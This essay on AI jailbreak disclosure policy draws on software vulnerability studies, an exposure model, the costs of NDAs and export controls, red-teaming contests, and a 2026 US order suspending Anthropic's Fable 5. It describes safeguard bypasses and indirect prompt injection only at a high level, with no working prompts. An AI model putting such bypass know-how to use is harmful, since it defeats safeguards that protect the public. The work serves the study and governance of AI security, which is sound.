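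Four years earlier, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied attacks in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* They used honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break into them, to compare three kinds of flaw: secret, public without a patch, and public with a patch. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. When a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. As with PHP, attackers can use the patch to find the flaw, even if nobody broke the embargo.

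*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) examined whether sending flaws through a private buyer helps, using two years of alerts from systems that detect attempted break-ins. Some of the flaws had come through programmes that pay the finder, tell the software's maker and protect their own customers while the maker works on a patch. Attackers were less likely to exploit these flaws than others, and attacks on them were fewer and spread more slowly. The programmes choose which flaws to buy, so these flaws may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis could not capture. The programmes also resemble 0DIN more than they resemble exploit brokers.

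Mitra and Ransbotham returned to the subject in 2015 with *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, which compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws whose details they limited. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The effect was stronger when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. The total number of attacks was about the same either way.

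Both studies found that limiting details slows attackers down. They differ on whether it reduces the total number of attacks, possibly because the private programmes withheld details and also protected customers before the patch was ready.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) contains evidence for both sides of the disclosure debate. Bilge and Dumitras searched records of the files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously known to be zero-days. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so secrecy had not protected the victims. After disclosure, however, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times.

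That increase overstates the damage from publication, because many of the attacks after publication would have hit computers that already had the patch, while an attack on a secret flaw is likely to succeed and often has a carefully chosen target. Even so, the difference between a few attackers with a secret exploit and thousands with a public one is too large to ignore.

### What does not carry over to AI models

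Much of the harm from publishing a software flaw falls on people who are slow to install the patch. Users of hosted models mostly don't have to install anything, because the developer changes the safeguards centrally. Publishing a jailbreak of a hosted model should therefore do harm for a shorter time than publishing a comparable software flaw, provided the developer acts.

Pressure from publication may also affect AI developers differently from the companies in the patching study. Those companies accepted that flaws were theirs to fix, whereas several AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Publication might force such a developer to fix a flaw when a private email would not, or the developer might block only the published prompt and leave the method working. No study appears to have measured which response is more common.

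Software and AI attacks also differ in how their harm should be measured. The software studies count attacks, which is sensible when the typical result is a hijacked computer. But when an attack on an AI model yields help with a biological weapon, a single success could matter more than thousands of failed attempts. Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that the total number of attacks stayed the same would then be little reassurance, because faster and wider spread gives more people a chance to succeed.

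Outsiders also cannot repeat these studies for jailbreaks. Anyone can set up a honeypot, and security companies see attacks on thousands of clients, but attempts to jailbreak a hosted model appear only in the developer's logs. A developer could measure how often people try a technique before and after its publication, and compare that with techniques reported privately. Even a few such comparisons would be better evidence than any now available.

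### Weighing secrecy against a faster fix

A simple calculation can show when restriction is likely to be worthwhile. Suppose a jailbreak takes T days to fix, and attackers have the same small chance, r, of obtaining it each day while it is secret. This daily rate is the sum of the rates of rediscovery and leaks.

The chance that the jailbreak is still secret after t days is e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over the whole period before the fix gives the expected number of days on which attackers do not have it, which is (1 − e^(−rT))/r. On the remaining days they do, so the expected number of exposed days is:

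T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

If the finder publishes the jailbreak at once, attackers have it until it is fixed, so the number of exposed days equals the number of days until the fix.

Now suppose that a developer fixes a published attack in 30 days but takes 60 to fix a restricted one, because it is under less pressure. At a leak rate of 0.004 a day, the restricted attack has about a 21% chance of leaking in those 60 days. These numbers are invented, though the difference in speed is slightly smaller than the patching study suggests.

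| | Attackers take 180 days on average to rediscover it | Attackers take 15 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rate of rediscovery | 0.0056 | 0.0667 |
| Daily rate including leaks (r) | 0.0096 | 0.0707 |
| Exposed days if restricted | About 14 | About 46 |
| Exposed days if published | 30 | 30 |

Restriction halves exposure when rediscovery is slow and increases it by about 50% when rediscovery is fast. Exposure is the same under both policies when attackers take about 44 days on average to rediscover an attack. Even without leaks, restriction would increase exposure if they took less than about 38 days.

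Software flaws usually take long enough to rediscover that restriction is favoured. If Android's first-month rediscovery rate of 13.9% continued indefinitely, the average wait for rediscovery would be about 200 days. At RAND's yearly rate, it would be about 17 years. Restriction is probably not favoured for jailbreaks of the weakest models in FAR.AI's tests, since an attacker could find a substitute in days or less. The case is less clear for an attack that takes a specialist seven hours, because it depends on how many specialists are looking and what else they are doing.

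Leaks can also reverse the result. In the slow case, admitting many more recipients might make the leak rate five times as high, which would raise the exposure from 14 days to about 29. The advantage over publication would almost disappear, even though the jailbreak would be no easier to find.

This result depends most on the assumption that publication speeds up the fix. If the developer also took 30 days after a private report, restriction would lead to fewer exposed days in both cases, about 4 when rediscovery is slow and about 18 when it is fast. A developer can move quickly without publication. Anthropic addressed a privately reported jailbreak in Fable 5 and redeployed the model 19 days after the US government restricted it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. But Anthropic was under unusually strong pressure because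 its main product was offline. A firm publication date might provide some of the same pressure at a much lower cost, which is the idea behind coordinated disclosure.

The calculation also treats all exposed days as equally harmful, which biases it against restriction. An attacker who rediscovers a jailbreak may keep it private, whereas publication gives it to everyone. In the fast case, restriction gives 46 exposed days and publication 30, so publication is worse if each of its exposed days does more than about one and a half times as much harm. Given how sharply attacks on software rose after disclosure, that could easily be true. But if many attackers can make a substitute jailbreak within days, an exposed day does similar harm under either policy.

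Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery is another simplification. In Chrome and Android, rediscovery was fastest in the first month and then slowed, presumably because the easy flaws were found first. A jailbreak that has stayed secret for a month is therefore probably harder to find than average, and the case for keeping it restricted may grow stronger with time. New tools can weaken that case, because a technique that is hard for people to find this year may be easy for an AI model to find next year.

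### When there is no fix

Some attacks, such as those on open-weight models, may never be fixed. Restriction can then only delay when attackers obtain them.

With the same invented rates, the average delay is 1/r, or about 105 days when rediscovery is slow and 14 when it is fast. Publication would leave users exposed for all 365 days of the first year, compared with about 264 days under restriction if rediscovery is slow and 351 if it is fast. Each further year would add almost a full year of exposure under either policy.

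A delay of 105 days is worth having if someone uses it. The UK AI Security Institute says strong safeguards can create a similar "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies prepare for a dangerous capability before it becomes cheap and widely available. If a jailbreak also works on closed models, their developers could use the delay to block it. If the attack helps with a biological weapon, companies that sell DNA could check whether their screening would catch the resulting orders.

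For an attack that works only on open-weight models, the delay is worth less, since users can remove those models' safeguards without a jailbreak.

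## What restrictions cost defenders

Rules that keep attack knowledge from attackers also hinder people doing useful work. Some spend time and money on compliance, and others drop lawful research because they fear breaking a rule (a chilling effect). Opponents of restrictions have predicted much more of this harm than they have documented, partly because research that never happens leaves little evidence.

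### What the export controls stopped

Most of the losses blamed on the export controls on intrusion software were only predicted. The warnings that the journalist Hoffman collected in early 2016 were mostly about the American draft rule, which never took effect, so nobody could check whether they were right. Two losses did occur in Britain and Japan, where the controls were already in force.

In 2015, Hewlett-Packard (HP) withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest planned for Tokyo that November, over new export controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement. HP then owned the Zero Day Initiative, which bought every flaw that contestants demonstrated and immediately sent the details to the affected company. Jewel Timpe, a manager at HP, told Threatpost that HP saw no quick and easy way to license these transfers during the contest. HP's statement, quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship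 of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, also blamed the difficulty of getting import and export licences "in real time". The organiser, Ruiu (2015), called the contest the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new controls in the announcement *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*.

That phrase overstates the damage. Ruiu planned to hold the contest anyway and was looking for other sponsors. HP still expected to take part in the next contest in Vancouver, because Canada's version of the rules was clearer. But HP reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice about the controls. Timpe would not confirm the figure, though Ruiu insisted it was "not a joke". If the figure is right, HP alone spent about 400 times what BIS later estimated as the yearly cost of all the extra American licence applications. When people struggle to interpret a rule, the applications may be a small part of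 its cost.

In the second case, Grant Willcox, an undergraduate at Northumbria University in England, studied ways to bypass a Microsoft tool that makes software harder to attack. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) reports that he left the exploits out of his dissertation. The university's ethics reviewers refused to let him publish them because someone might use them to attack a company. He then considered giving them only to responsible researchers and companies, but concluded that he would need an export licence to send them outside Britain. He kept them private until he could get legal advice.

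Export law allowed Willcox to publish, since published material is exempt, but it stopped him from using the safer alternative, a small version of vetted access. He may have been too cautious, since the controls were not meant to cover exploits themselves, but researchers abroad who knew the Microsoft tool well still lost the chance to comment on his results.

A German researcher writing for RCE Security pointed out another problem with relying on the exemption for published work. Bounty programmes pay only for flaws that the finder reports privately before disclosure, so a researcher who publishes to avoid needing a licence gives up the reward.

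In 2017 the Wassenaar members added an exemption for vulnerability disclosure that would probably have covered most of what HP needed. It would have helped Willcox less, because some of the people he wanted to consult were not responsible for fixing the tool.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

American restrictions on dangerous pathogens have a longer record. After someone mailed anthrax spores to several Americans in 2001, Congress passed two laws that limited who could handle "select agents", the organisms and toxins on a government list of dangerous ones. Laboratories had to register, secure their stocks and put their staff through background checks.

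In 2010, Dias and co-authors examined whether these laws had harmed research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. They compared the number of research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002, and did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not restrict. The figures below come from Morse (2015), *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others.

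| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after 2002, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times as high |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times as high |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unrestricted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times as high |

Dias and co-authors summarised this as a roughly two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on select agents. But the unrestricted research also became more expensive. If the same trend affected all three subjects, the additional increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

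The study does not establish that the laws caused even this smaller increase. Morse notes that it did not account for changes in the kind of research scientists were doing, or for the high cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to research grants, though this presumably affected *Klebsiella* research too. Funding for select agents rose sharply after the attacks, which can itself reduce the number of papers per dollar while new laboratories start up. Morse was not a neutral critic, because he had co-chaired the committee that designed the original American controls in 1996, but these objections are fair.

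Researchers' accounts make it more plausible that the laws were partly responsible for making research slower and more expensive. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that some scientists said the paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Research money was going to guards, walls and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an American army laboratory, said clearance to enter its most secure area took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the less secure laboratory where they trained. Some of that delay came from the army's own rules.

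Surveys in 2004 and 2005 found that over 20% of select-agent researchers thought the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40% had used research money for security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these organisms, but many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

Some of the predicted harm did not happen. The number of papers rose each year, new scientists entered the field, and the work spread to more institutions instead of concentrating in a few. But authors left the field faster than those in the comparison group. Grant reported that American laboratories collaborated less with foreign ones on both anthrax and Ebola, but according to Morse, the study found a decline only for anthrax.

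The laws restricted organisms, which need locked freezers and guarded buildings. A collection of jailbreaks would be much cheaper to protect, so the anthrax figures are a poor guide to the cost. Background checks, record-keeping and the delays they cause are more comparable.

### What NDAs do to jailbreak researchers

The evidence on AI consists mainly of contract terms and personal accounts. The biology bounties' NDAs leave it unclear whether a participant who finds an attack may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also read the NDAs as preventing participants from warning governments, but they do not describe a case in which an NDA stopped a needed warning. Participants' silence would matter less if developers shared reports with each other, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they do.

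Some researchers avoid the programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a forum user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Other users objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. These comments come from people who chose to complain, so they cannot show how many suitable testers the NDA put off.

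Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. NDAs may be one reason, but some people want attention and others do not know where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know about the existing reporting channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 reporting systems they compared accepted anonymous reports. A developer could address these problems without changing its NDA.

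Reporting outside a bounty programme can also fail. Barton-Cooper got no reply to a report sent to the address that SpaceXAI's bounty rules give for problems with its models, though this is one person's experience with one company. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, gets more attention. It tests models for several developers and has contacts at others. Even so, developers dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and do not promise to act.

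### Legal fear and safe harbours

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually means asking it for things its terms of use forbid. According to Stanford HAI, leading developers' terms prohibited outside safety research, and researchers who did it risked losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith.

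No survey appears to have measured how many AI safety researchers have withheld findings or abandoned projects because they feared legal consequences. The open letter shows that the worry was widespread, but not how much work it prevented. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted some AI researchers over their work and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings. This is evidence of actual pressure, but not of how common it is.

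OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the safe-harbour proposal, according to *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. Cohere, another AI developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers appropriately disclosed their findings, but made no explicit legal promise.

The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main American anti-hacking law. HackerOne asked the department to explain how this policy applied to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Breaking into a server fits the idea of a security test more easily than persuading a chatbot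 to give dangerous advice.

In January 2026, HackerOne offered its customers a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action, makes limited exceptions to its terms of service, and supports the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. This would remove much of the fear of testing one company's model. But adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so someone who tries a jailbreak on five companies' models would need protection from all five.

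A safe harbour also does not release anyone from an NDA, so a tester may be allowed to attack a model but not to describe the result.

Developers can reduce the legal risk by inviting testers, but invited testers are less independent. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects members of its testing network through applications and commissions their work, and that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers who want to examine a weakness that OpenAI has not asked about have to do so outside the network.

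### Who finds jailbreaks

How much vetting hampers defenders also depends on whether the people who find jailbreaks can pass the checks. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. They approached the most active people in online discussions, then asked them to suggest others.

Half of the 28 interviewees had a postgraduate degree, and some worked at Microsoft, Google or large universities. Four had no degree. Two of them had finished their education at high school, one had dropped out of community college, and one was self-taught. Job titles included research scientist and penetration tester, but also artist, game designer and inventory worker at a cannabis farm. A check for formal credentials would have admitted most of the group but excluded some people whom their peers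 considered worth interviewing.

That was before developers added strong classifiers, and models have become harder to break since. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) tested 92 people, half of whom rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking as low. According to a summary by Inie and colleagues, people without specialist training could jailbreak models, but those who rated their knowledge higher tended to do better. Jailbreaking therefore takes skill, but people can acquire that skill without a qualification.

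Anthropic's early tests of its classifiers were more open than a credential check would be. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company invited 405 people to attack a prototype. Applicants described themselves as newcomers, part-time hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and some did it full-time. According to HackAPrompt, which runs jailbreaking contests, Valen Tagliabue won Anthropic's contest on the same kind of classifier and had a background in psychology. He had already won a HackAPrompt contest, so he would have passed a check of past results but not a computer-science degree requirement.

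Open contests attract far more people than the invited programmes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 on Arena, a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan. Participants attacked 22 AI models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded, for $171,000 in prizes (less than $3 per success).

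A later contest tested agents with indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants produced 8,648 different successful attacks on 13 models, an average of about 19 per participant. The UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers sponsored the contest. By August 2026, Gray Swan had held six rounds of such contests in under a year, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

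These totals show that open entry produces many attacks, but not how many came from people without credentials. The organisers could find out by asking participants about their education and employment and comparing the answers with each participant's results. The contests also mostly concern agents, so success in them may not predict success at getting a model to help with biological weapons.

Academic researchers produce many of the datasets for testing models. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) identified 107 datasets and code collections, of which universities produced 39 alone and 34 with companies. Open-source communities produced another 15. The study also reports interviews with 22 people who build such datasets or do related work. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.

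Students can usually prove that they belong to a university, but they may have few publications and no record of reporting flaws. Independent jailbreakers may have a long record but no employer in the field. A scheme that requires both affiliation and experience could exclude many people in both groups, and accepting either one would exclude far fewer.

Researchers outside North America and Europe may face a further disadvantage if the people vetting them do not recognise their universities or certificates. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, organised a 2026 testing exercise in several Asia-Pacific languages with more than 80 experts in AI, security, linguistics and other fields. A linguist can find failures in a regional language that an English-speaking security firm would miss, but would probably struggle to meet a requirement for security certificates. Even the reporting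 tool by Longpre and colleagues was based mainly on advice from North American and European organisations.

Restricting access to jailbreaks may make the people excluded worse at finding new ones, even if they can still report those they find. Inie and colleagues describe how early jailbreakers shared screenshots on Twitter and Reddit, and how a few prolific users' collections became a resource for everyone, including developers who urgently needed testers. A newcomer today could still learn from older attacks and contests, but would learn more slowly if only people who were already experts could see the best recent examples.

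### How much better rules would help

Supporters of vetted access can reply that these costs come mainly from badly designed restrictions. A fixed-term embargo would replace permanent secrecy, a reporting channel open to anyone would help people who cannot join a bounty programme, and admission by track record would let in skilled people without formal credentials.

The embargo would probably do the most good. Before bounty programmes began using NDAs widely, security researchers typically kept their findings quiet for a few months, during which they could privately tell other affected parties. Restoring that arrangement, with explicit permission to warn governments, would remove the most harmful effects of the current biology NDAs. But if the working prompt stayed confidential after the embargo, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, other researchers would still have to apply for access to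 replicate a result, or trust the finder.

A reporting channel that anyone can use, such as the SpaceXAI address Barton-Cooper wrote to, is less useful if the developer doesn't have to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a developer may even have a legal reason to ignore reports, since a record that it knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. The channel would need a deadline for replies and somewhere to appeal if the developer missed it. It would also need to pay bounties to attract people who could earn a living from other security work.

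Admitting people by track record would suit someone like Tagliabue, and newcomers can build a record in open contests. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched a $300,000 challenge meant to attract people of all backgrounds. But a good record under an online nickname does not prove who someone is. A scheme could accept anonymous reports and require identification only from people who want to read restricted material, though some capable researchers would still refuse to identify themselves. Students could qualify through a supervisor who takes responsibility for them.

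None of these changes would remove the delays that restrictions cause. HP was a known company with years of experience and an obvious defensive purpose, so it would have passed almost any vetting. It still withdrew from the Tokyo contest because it could not get permission quickly enough to report each flaw to the company that had to fix it. A vetted-access scheme could avoid this by approving routine transfers in advance, so that a recipient who finds a related weakness can tell the affected developer the same day.

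## Enforcing restrictions through contracts, export law and nationality rules

A scheme that vets its recipients still needs a way to make them keep their promises. Its organisers may also want to stop outsiders from publishing attacks they discover independently, which is much harder. Contracts, trade-secret law, sanctions and export controls each bind different people. In June 2026, the US government tried restricting the AI model instead of the attack.

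### Non-disclosure agreements

An NDA binds only the people who sign it, so another researcher who independently finds the same jailbreak can publish it. A researcher can also keep the freedom to publish by refusing to sign, but in OpenAI's biology programme that means giving up a chance at $50,000.

Enforcing an NDA in court would be difficult. The developer would have to prove who leaked the jailbreak and that it suffered a loss. When universal jailbreaks are as common as FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5, a defendant could plausibly say that a stranger had found the same one. If the developer won, a court could award money or order the leaker to stop, but other people would still have the jailbreak. Exclusion from future programmes is probably a stronger threat, though only to people who want to take part again.

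### Trade-secret law and sanctions

Trade-secret law applies to some people who never signed an agreement, such as a thief or a company that knowingly buys stolen material. It does not prohibit independent discovery, which the main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, expressly treats as lawful.

The Act protects information only if secrecy gives it economic value and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that sells exploits easily meets this test, so prosecutors could charge Peter Williams with stealing trade secrets, though they did so only about three years after the thefts began. A jailbreak less clearly qualifies, because the developer of the model it works on wants to fix the flaw, and once a fix works, the jailbreak may no longer be a trade secret.

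The US Treasury can use sanctions to punish a foreign exploit broker whom American police cannot arrest. It freezes the broker's American assets and forbids Americans to deal with the broker. This hurts a business that needs Western banks, but it hardly affects someone who posts jailbreaks for fun. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the law behind many American sanctions bars controls on "informational materials". The Treasury could therefore punish someone for paying a sanctioned broker more easily than for sending the broker a published article about jailbreaks.

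### When a recipient's own law overrides the contract

A recipient may want to keep a secret but be legally required to reveal it. The Chinese regulation behind Microsoft's cuts to its early warnings, for example, gives manufacturers 48 hours to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry. It also forbids people to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese company cannot escape these duties by signing an American NDA. The organisation that shared the information could expel the company afterwards, but the ministry would still have the report.

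The ministry has expected more than the reporting duty requires. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell to the foundation that maintains the affected software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly. Alibaba did not make the software, so the 48-hour rule for manufacturers did not clearly apply.

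The duty could apply more directly to jailbreaks than it did to Microsoft's early warnings. If an organisation warns a Chinese AI developer about a jailbreak that also works on the developer's model, the flaw is in the developer's own product. It is unclear whether the ministry would treat a jailbreak as a flaw in a network product, but the organisation should assume that the state may learn whatever it sends the developer.

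Other governments also require reports, though usually fewer. Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. This duty does not cover flaws that only a researcher knows about.

### Banning publication in the United States

A government that wants to silence independent discoverers has to restrict publication directly. In the United States, the First Amendment makes this difficult, especially if the government tries to block publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must prove publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

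The government came closest to meeting this standard in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily banned the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster, though he doubted the article was a do-it-yourself guide.

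About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on the ban, so the case did not settle whether the government can suppress dangerous information assembled from public sources, a category that includes many jailbreaks.

The next major dispute was over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had described an encryption method in a paper, in source code (program text that people can read) and in English instructions. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed an export licence for all three, though it later withdrew its claim about the paper. When the Commerce Department took over the licensing, it adopted rules that exempted source code printed on paper but covered the same code on a floppy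 disk.

In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint with poor safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

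Fletcher did not rule out all licensing. A scheme with a short, fixed deadline and prompt access to a judge might have survived, and the government had not argued that Bernstein's code posed an immediate danger to the nation. The decision lost its force within months, when Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. But the government relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place.

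In 2000, a different appeals court heard a challenge to the same rules from Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it held that the government could still regulate what the code does if the regulation met a moderately demanding test, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules did.

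In February 2026, Judge Krause (2026) reviewed these decisions in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about computer files for 3D-printing guns, and took a narrower view. Krause held that the First Amendment does not cover code that only makes a machine do something, without any expressive purpose or use. The people challenging the law lost because they had not explained what ideas their files expressed. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code.

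New Jersey's law is a form of vetted access backed by criminal penalties. Within the state, people may send the files only to licensed or registered gun manufacturers. Krause did not decide whether such a law could survive if the files were expressive, so the ruling is only limited support for a legislature considering copying the law for jailbreaks.

Krause also discusses a precedent that may be closer to jailbreaks, since it concerned code for defeating a protection. In 2001, an appeals court in New York upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court said the First Amendment never protects using code to communicate with a computer, but can protect using it to communicate with another programmer. Even then, the government could restrict the code because of what it made a computer do.

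Typing a jailbreak prompt into a chatbot operates a machine, while printing it in a paper on why safeguards fail communicates with other researchers. A ban on posting working prompts would therefore probably have a better chance in court than a ban on explaining the method, though neither outcome is certain. Jailbreak prompts are written in ordinary English, and Fletcher considered Bernstein's English instructions nearer to the core of free speech than the code. The government would also have a weak case if a prompt helped only with minor misuse.

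### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order restricted access to the models, so it avoided the problem of banning publication. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive work.

On 11 June, Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials about the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the government's request. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

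Officials spent much of the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave it 90 minutes to comply. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, but not permanent residents. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

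The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of what had happened. The government's came mainly from David Sacks, a White House technology adviser. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his posts. Anthropic gave its account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Point in dispute | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
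|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocked | Restricted hacking abilities that made the model a cyberweapon | A few minor software flaws that people already knew about |
| What happened before the order | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak |
| Whether a China-linked group had gained access | Officials suspected it, according to press reports | Officials did not raise it when discussing the jailbreak |

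Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat, because none was as capable as Mythos.

### How serious the jailbreak was

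The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic's position on the jailbreak itself. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models matched Fable 5's results. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and an order to Anthropic could not affect it.

Anthropic ran those tests, but an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, had also read Amazon's report, which Anthropic gave her. She runs the security company Luta Security and had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she said the researchers had used flaws that were already public and others they had planted themselves. The report discussed no new flaws in real software. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argued that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and that Anthropic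 could not remove it without making the model worse at repairing software.

By 16 June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In an extract published by SecurityWeek, the signatories called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence that defenders valued the models, but it provides little information about the jailbreak.

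The government may have had better reason to worry about Fable 5's safeguards as a whole. On release day, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Within hours, the team could get malicious answers to single questions, and over two more days it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)). This sounds more serious than Amazon's result, but nobody has shown that it prompted the order. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

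In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because letters to individual companies do not require such a review. Without seeing the assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of a greater danger or misjudged a minor one. A shared severity scale would have helped only if both sides had agreed on the facts they were rating.

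### Whether the government had the authority

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the department send a particular company a letter saying that it needs a licence because foreign military intelligence might obtain its product. The department can send this letter without public consultation, so it can act within hours.

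The main legal doubt was whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the user receives answers but never a copy of the model. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote access to software was not an export unless it transferred the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it.

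In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's position at least plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that might include some of a model's answers about hacking. But most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so this argument supports a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards cannot reliably block the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to write a licensing law with clear standards.

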